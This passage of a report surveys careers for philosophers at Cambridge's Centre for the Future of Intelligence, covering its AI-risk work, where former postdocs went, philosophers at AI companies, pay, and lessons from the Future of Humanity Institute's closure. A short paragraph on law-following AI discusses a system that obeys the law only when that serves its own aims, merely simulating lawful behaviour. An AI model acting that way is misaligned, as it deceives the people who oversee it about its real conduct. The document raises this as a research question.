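The three staff members are Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and Christoph Winter. The staff count is probably too low, because it leaves out people whose public profiles contain little about their research. The news items are a tiny sample and cover all three of the institute's centres. Counting programmes treats them as equal in size, which they may not be. A quarter is a reasonable guess for the centre as a whole, with a plausible range of 15% to 40%.

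The share is probably lower among the philosophers. Henry Shevlin's CV from June (Shevlin, 2026) lists 22 selected academic publications, and judging by their titles, none is mainly about catastrophic risk. However, one of the eleven postgraduate modules he designed and taught was AI Safety & Existential Risk.

The centre's work on AI risk includes AI: Futures and Responsibility, a joint programme with CSER that studies extreme and long-lasting effects of AI and tries to get policies adopted. In July 2026 the Institute for Technology and Humanity announced that Ó hÉigeartaigh, Pacchiardi and José Hernández-Orallo had joined a panel of 60 experts who advise the EU on the risks of general-purpose AI models. Their terms last two years.

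CFI is also helping to build the field of law-following AI, which aims to design AI agents that refuse illegal orders and won't use illegal means to carry out legal ones. CFI supported a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge in August 2025, described in the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. It then co-hosted a second meeting, according to the Institute's *Workshop on Law-Following AI 2026*.

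If it worked, law-following AI would reduce both catastrophic misuse and some kinds of loss of control, since most ways of causing a catastrophe are illegal. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, thinks an AI system could coherently have legal duties without being a person. The harder problem is a system that obeys the law only when doing so serves its aims. Unless developers can detect that, she argues, the framework could reward "the simulation, rather than the substance, of lawful behaviour".

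Law-following AI is a good opening for philosophers. It raises, in a more practical form, much the same question as the old Agents and Persons project, which studied corporations and nations for lessons about nonhuman agents. It also requires an account of the difference between obeying a rule and merely acting as if one did.

Cultural research can also bear on AI risk. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper on the AI race is partly a study of rhetoric, and CFI's Global Politics of AI project belongs to both the Futures and Responsibility and the Narratives and Justice programmes. But most of the work on gender, history and representation is only weakly connected to AI risk. It is valuable in its own right, but someone who wants to reduce the chance of a catastrophe would do better to join a different programme.

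### What working across disciplines demands

Philosophers who work on AI risk at CFI can expect to write with other people and to publish outside philosophy. The nine papers listed on the AI: Futures and Responsibility page on foresight all have more than one author, and none appeared in a philosophy journal. They came out in places such as *Futures*, *Nature Machine Intelligence* and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, or as preprints. Vold wrote a 2023 paper with Hernández-Orallo and other computer scientists on how to assess AI models that respond to prompts.

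Research on minds leaves more room for traditional philosophy. Of the 22 publications on Shevlin's list, 15 have him as the only author, and about a third appeared in philosophy journals. Those published elsewhere include a short paper for a robotics conference and BIG-bench, a large set of tests for language models with hundreds of co-authors. A philosopher's contribution is hard to see in a paper with so many authors, so it makes sense to also write some papers alone or as first author.

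How much technical knowledge a philosopher needs depends on the question. Designing a test for an AI agent takes some programming and statistics. Criticising what other people conclude from the test takes less, but still requires understanding how the system was trained and what it could have memorised. In *Adrià Segarra Torné*, Segarra recounts coming to philosophy from engineering. Shevlin took a first degree in classics and came through cognitive science, with a doctorate on consciousness, perception and short-term memory. So a philosopher doesn't need a computer science degree to do well at CFI, but does need to know at least one science well enough to argue with the people who practise it.

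## Where people go next and how other routes compare

Former CFI philosophers have mostly stayed in universities. Of the six people with some training in philosophy who left research posts at CFI for jobs on the public record, five went to other universities and one to a nonprofit. A seventh, Henry Shevlin, joined Google DeepMind in May 2026 but still has a role at CFI. Only two of the seven joined a philosophy department.

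### Where the postdocs went

| Destination | Name | Years at CFI | Next post | Latest known post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy department | Ali Boyle | Until 2022 | Assistant professor, London School of Economics (LSE) | Associate professor, LSE |
| Philosophy department | Karina Vold | 2017–20 | Assistant professor, Toronto, shared with an institute for the history and philosophy of science | Same |
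| Other academic post | Rune Nyrup | 2017–23 | Associate professor, science studies, Aarhus | Same |
| Other academic post | John Zerilli | Until about 2021 | Leverhulme Trust fellow, Oxford | Senior lecturer, King's College London |
| Other academic post | Yang Liu | Until about 2022 | Research assistant professor of humanities, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) | Same, but unconfirmed for 2026 |
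| AI company | Henry Shevlin | 2017 to now | Philosopher, Google DeepMind | Same, alongside CFI |
| Nonprofit | Jess Whittlestone | There in 2020, exact dates unclear | Head of AI policy, Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Same, but unconfirmed for 2026 |
| Government | None found | – | – | – |
| Out of the field | None found | – | – | – |

Boyle and Vold, the two who reached philosophy departments, had both worked on Kinds of Intelligence, the programme on animal and machine minds. LSE hired Boyle as a specialist in nonhuman minds (LSE, 2022), and LSE's *Ali Boyle* shows that she has since been promoted and leads a funded project on memory. Philosophy shares Vold's post with another department, according to University of Toronto's *Karina Vold*. Whittlestone had the job closest to AI risk, as deputy director of AI: Futures and Responsibility, and went into policy. She is also the least clear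 case of a philosopher, since CSaP's *Dr Jess Whittlestone* lists a master's in mathematics and philosophy but a doctorate in behavioural science.

Three people are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because philosophy departments want philosophy publications, and CFI's work on minds produces more of those than its work on risk does. Philosophers who move to a department can still work on AI risk. Vold says in *Karina Vold*, a profile for the Future of Life Institute's network of existential safety researchers, that she wants to study the longer-term dangers of advanced AI.

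Some of these moves took a long time. Nyrup's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists three years as a postdoc and three more as a senior research fellow before Aarhus. Zerilli moved several times. He was due to start at Oxford in 2021, according to an author note in The Portobello Bookshop's *John Zerilli*, and joined Edinburgh in May 2023, according to the Centre for Technomoral Futures' *John Zerilli*. Schmidt Sciences' *John Zerilli* listed him at King's by July 2026. Liu had been at Cambridge since 2015, before CFI opened, and HKUST's *Dr. LIU Yang* dates his move to Hong Kong to September 2022.

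Two more philosophers held other kinds of posts at CFI. Geoff Keeling was a research assistant in 2019–20 while finishing a philosophy doctorate at Bristol. He then spent a year as a postdoc at Stanford and moved to Google in 2021, first as a bioethicist and later as a research scientist. Beba Cibralic, who has a philosophy doctorate from Georgetown, was a visiting scholar at CFI and now researches AI governance at RAND, an American research nonprofit, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Beba Cibralic*.

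CFI hasn't published a full list of its former postdocs, so nobody outside the centre can say exactly how many are missing from the table. CFI originally planned for about ten postdocs at a time. If they changed every two or three years from April 2017, between 30 and 50 people have held these posts. If a quarter to a third were philosophers, that makes 8 to 17, and the table is missing roughly one to ten of them.

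On a page from early 2023, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence said its staff had gone on to tenure and other positions at Toronto, Glasgow, LSE and Oxford. Nobody in the table went to Glasgow, so the table may be missing at least one success, though that person may not have been a philosopher. But people who do well in academia are the easiest to find, because universities give them a public page that lists their earlier jobs. Someone who now works for a bank or a government department may have no such page, so the two empty rows are only weak evidence that nobody left for government or gave up on the field.

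A list like this also can't show that CFI caused the outcomes. Boyle already had a Cambridge doctorate and a research fellowship at one of the university's colleges before joining, so she might well have reached LSE anyway. People from a comparable centre have made similar moves. Atoosa Kasirzadeh left Edinburgh's Centre for Technomoral Futures in 2024 for Carnegie Mellon University, where she has a post partly in philosophy, according to the centre's *Past Academic Staff*. A real test would compare CFI's postdocs with applicants it narrowly rejected, but no one has published one.

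### Philosophers at AI companies

AI companies now compete for philosophers, which is the biggest change since most of these people left CFI. The best public list is Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* (2026), which the philosophy news site first published on 17 March. The original list had four philosophers at Anthropic, including Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, and five at Google DeepMind, including Iason Gabriel and Kasirzadeh. In July the site added Harvey Lederman, who was joining Anthropic to work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) and on the character of its models. Readers added more names in the comments, including people at Meta and Microsoft.

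Ten philosophers at two companies is a lot compared with CFI, where at least four of the 20 academics are philosophers, but it is very few jobs for a whole profession. Press coverage has made the opportunity sound larger. The University of Richmond's *Why Are Big AI Labs Hiring So Many Philosophers?* (2026) cites Benjamin Sutherland's report in The Economist that AI labs sometimes make philosophers an offer before they graduate. Sutherland and Steinbauer (2026), in *News*, both cite American unemployment rates for 2024, which were 5.1% for philosophy graduates and 7% for computer science graduates. Those rates cover graduates in every kind of work, so they are very weak evidence about research jobs at AI companies.

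Kagan's *The Philosophy Job Market Deepfake (guest post)* challenges the idea that AI has opened up a new career path for philosophers. Some comments on the Daily Nous list support him. One reader, about to finish a PhD in AI ethics and governance, found that most company jobs required hands-on programming. Another, Samuel Elgin, does paid philosophical work for AI firms, but it is light consultancy rather than a career. He gives a model a moral dilemma, presses it on the weak points of its answer and writes up how well it reasoned.

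Shevlin's move shows that CFI can lead to one of the better jobs. According to Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role*, he will work on machine consciousness, relationships between people and AI, and readiness for artificial general intelligence. But he had advantages that a postdoc two years out of a doctorate will not have. He had spent nine years at CFI, and his CV also lists a $50,000 gift from Google in 2022 for research on language models and empathy, and a public following of about 40,000.

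### How the routes compare

The table gives a rough judgement of each route in late 2026. Individual jobs differ a lot, and there is especially little evidence about government institutes.

| Route | Pay | Security | Freedom to publish | Closeness to AI risk | Return to a philosophy department |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFI | University scale | Low for postdocs | High | Moderate | Good with philosophy publications |
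| CSER | University scale | Low for postdocs | High | High, but shared with other risks | Harder |
| Other university centres | University scale | Low for postdocs | High | Varies, often low | Good with philosophy publications |
| AI companies | Probably highest | Moderate | Limited | Varies, can be very high | Good for people who keep a university post |
| Government institutes | Usually above a postdoc | Moderate | Limited | Often high | Harder |
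| Nonprofits | Often well above a postdoc | Depends on donors | Fairly high | High at specialist ones | Harder |

**Pay.** Moving to another university wouldn't change pay much. The University of Glasgow offered £41,064 to £46,049 for a *Research Associate in Philosophy*, a postdoc on the ethics of brain technology starting in April 2026. CFI's digital minds postdoc has the same maximum and starts about £3,400 lower. Nonprofits can pay much more. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the think tank that hired Whittlestone, offered £70,000 to £90,000 for a *Biosecurity Policy Manager* in a vacancy that closed in January 2026. The minimum is about 50% above the top of CFI's postdoc scale, though the job wasn't in AI. AI companies rarely publish what they pay philosophers, but they very likely pay the most, since they generally pay researchers far more than universities do.

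**Security.** Jobs at CSER are no more secure than those at CFI, since it belongs to the same institute and also relies on fixed-term posts. Edinburgh is similar. Fabio Tollon was a postdoc there from 2023 to 2026 on a programme about responsible AI and then became a teaching fellow in philosophy, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Fabio Tollon*. Company jobs usually have no end date, but a company can close a team when its priorities change. Moneywise warns that students who take a philosophy degree to join an AI lab may find that the vacancies have gone by the time they finish.

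**Freedom to publish.** CFI's clearest advantage over a company is that university researchers don't need an employer's approval for their conclusions. Keeling publishes a good deal while working at Google, including a paper in *Nature* on the ethics of AI agents with Gabriel and others. But he says on his website that he and Winnie Street wrote their forthcoming book on AI welfare as fellows of the Institute of Philosophy in London. A university affiliation probably makes it easier to write about a subject on which Google may not want to appear to have a view.

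Daniel Fogal, who teaches bioethics at New York University, worries that philosophers will feel pushed into AI, and thinks the best philosophy is slow and doesn't follow the market. A two-year postdoc allows little time for slow work, but its holder can at least spend that time on a question with no product application.

**Closeness to AI risk.** CSER is the obvious choice for a philosopher who cares only about catastrophes, although it also works on pandemics and climate change. A company post, such as Lederman's, can bring a philosopher closer still, because the company is building the systems in question. But Shevlin's subjects are further from catastrophe, so the employer's name is a poor guide to how closely a job deals with AI risk. Company posts also carry a conflict of interest. One reader of the Daily Nous list suspected that companies hire philosophers partly to make their products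 more acceptable to the public. Someone who thinks the companies are moving too fast may not want to help them.

Philosophy can also be useful at a nonprofit. In *The Strategist's Dilemma* (2026), Cibralic applies a standard distinction from ethics to American AI strategy. National leaders have special, agent-relative duties to their own citizens and an agent-neutral duty to prevent grave harm to anyone. Cibralic argues that the danger of an irreversible catastrophe limits which strategies are permissible, and that leaders may favour their own citizens only within that limit, whereas the usual approach would be to weigh the two duties against each other. RAND published the paper openly, and it is closer to AI risk than most of what CFI's philosophers write.

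The nearest example in government is Dylan White, who earned a doctorate in AI ethics at the University of Guelph and now leads AI strategy and governance in the office of a Canadian province's chief information officer. Institutes that test advanced models, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, work much more directly on AI risk, but they mostly want technical or policy skills, so a philosopher would need one of those as well.

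**Returning to a philosophy department.** The job market has moved in favour of people with CFI's kind of experience. Leiter Reports' *The demand for philosophy of AI in job ads* (2026) cites an analysis by the philosopher Charles Lassiter in which more than 20% of philosophy job advertisements mentioned AI, and predicts many weak appointments because few philosophers have real expertise in the subject. If so, a former CFI postdoc should stand out. However, an advertisement can mention AI without making it the main speciality. The demand also may not last, because departments that have hired their specialist won't need another for years. The introduction to Lassiter's *AI in the Philosophy Job Market (guest post)* describes much of the activity as "catch-up", as AI becomes an ordinary branch of applied philosophy like bioethics.

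Some philosophers at companies have avoided the difficulty of returning to academia by never fully leaving it. Kasirzadeh lists her posts at Carnegie Mellon and DeepMind together in *Atoosa Kasirzadeh*, and Lederman plans to go on teaching at New York University. A reader of the Daily Nous list mentioned that Pak-Hang Wong returned to academia after working in industry. But combining the two is much easier for someone who already has an established university job. For a new PhD who might want to teach philosophy later, a few years at CFI followed by a company job is probably safer than the reverse.

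### What the closure of the Future of Humanity Institute means for CFI

A host university can close any of these centres for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the centre's research. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, was better known for work on AI risk than CFI has ever been. FHI was part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which stopped it from raising money and hiring starting in 2020, according to the institute's closing statement. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

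Donors could not save FHI because Oxford, its host university, would not let it take their donations or renew its researchers' fixed-term contracts. CFI has the same weakness, because Cambridge could also decline to renew its researchers' contracts.

In most other ways CFI's position is almost the opposite of FHI's. Its known problem is money, but the university has sought donors for it and created permanent posts there, so it seems to want the centre to continue. CFI also teaches degree courses, which FHI did not, and a university can't easily drop a course with students halfway through it. Stephen Cave helps to run both CFI and ITH, the body above it, so CFI has a say there.

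Those protections cover permanent staff much better than postdocs. If money ran short, Cambridge could keep the courses and permanent staff within ITH and let the research posts lapse one by one, so a postdoc might lose their job even if the centre survived. At FHI, the first warning was that hiring stopped, more than three years before the institute closed. CFI was still advertising jobs in the summer of 2026.

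### What career advisers tell philosophers

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, published its review of academic philosophy in August 2019. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI alignment, criticised the review on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people interested in doing the most good. He probably did so that month or soon after, since he called the review recent.

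Wei Dai could name only two people with a background in philosophy who worked on technical AI safety, one of them Bostrom. The review suggested journalism and technology policy to people leaving academia, which he thought a waste of a philosophical education. He wanted philosophers to reframe problems they already knew as questions about AI. In decision theory, for example, they usually ask which theory best fits human intuitions about rational choice. For alignment, he argued, it would be more useful to ask what would happen if an AI followed each theory, and whether people would like the result.

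Arden Koehler, the review's main author, replied that the suggestions about journalism and policy were for people who wanted to stop doing philosophy. She agreed that philosophers could help with alignment and expanded the review. She recommended CFI only very mildly, as one of several organisations that "seem to do a bit of philosophy each", along with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, AI Impacts and Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. She also thought FHI would welcome philosophers working on AI, but that option no longer exists.

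They disagreed most about working independently. Wei Dai expected safety organisations to be reluctant to hire someone with mainly a philosophy background, so such a person might first need a grant to work independently and prove their value. Koehler feared that recommending this would encourage people who couldn't get a job in philosophy to try it, which she thought would rarely be the right choice. A CFI postdoc avoids much of the problem because it gives a philosopher a salary, colleagues and a chance to build a record in AI, but few people get one.

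In 2026, 80,000 Hours puts five AI-focused careers first: governance and policy, technical safety research, information security, AI hardware, and work on AI safety and governance related to China. Its other top paths include journalism and global priorities research, but not academic philosophy. The 2019 review is still the only career review of academic philosophy in its archive. A philosopher following the current advice would start with governance or technical safety and consider CFI mainly for its work in those areas. The one clear opening for more traditional philosophy is the moral status of digital minds, which 80,000 Hours lists as an emerging challenge and on which CFI is already hiring.
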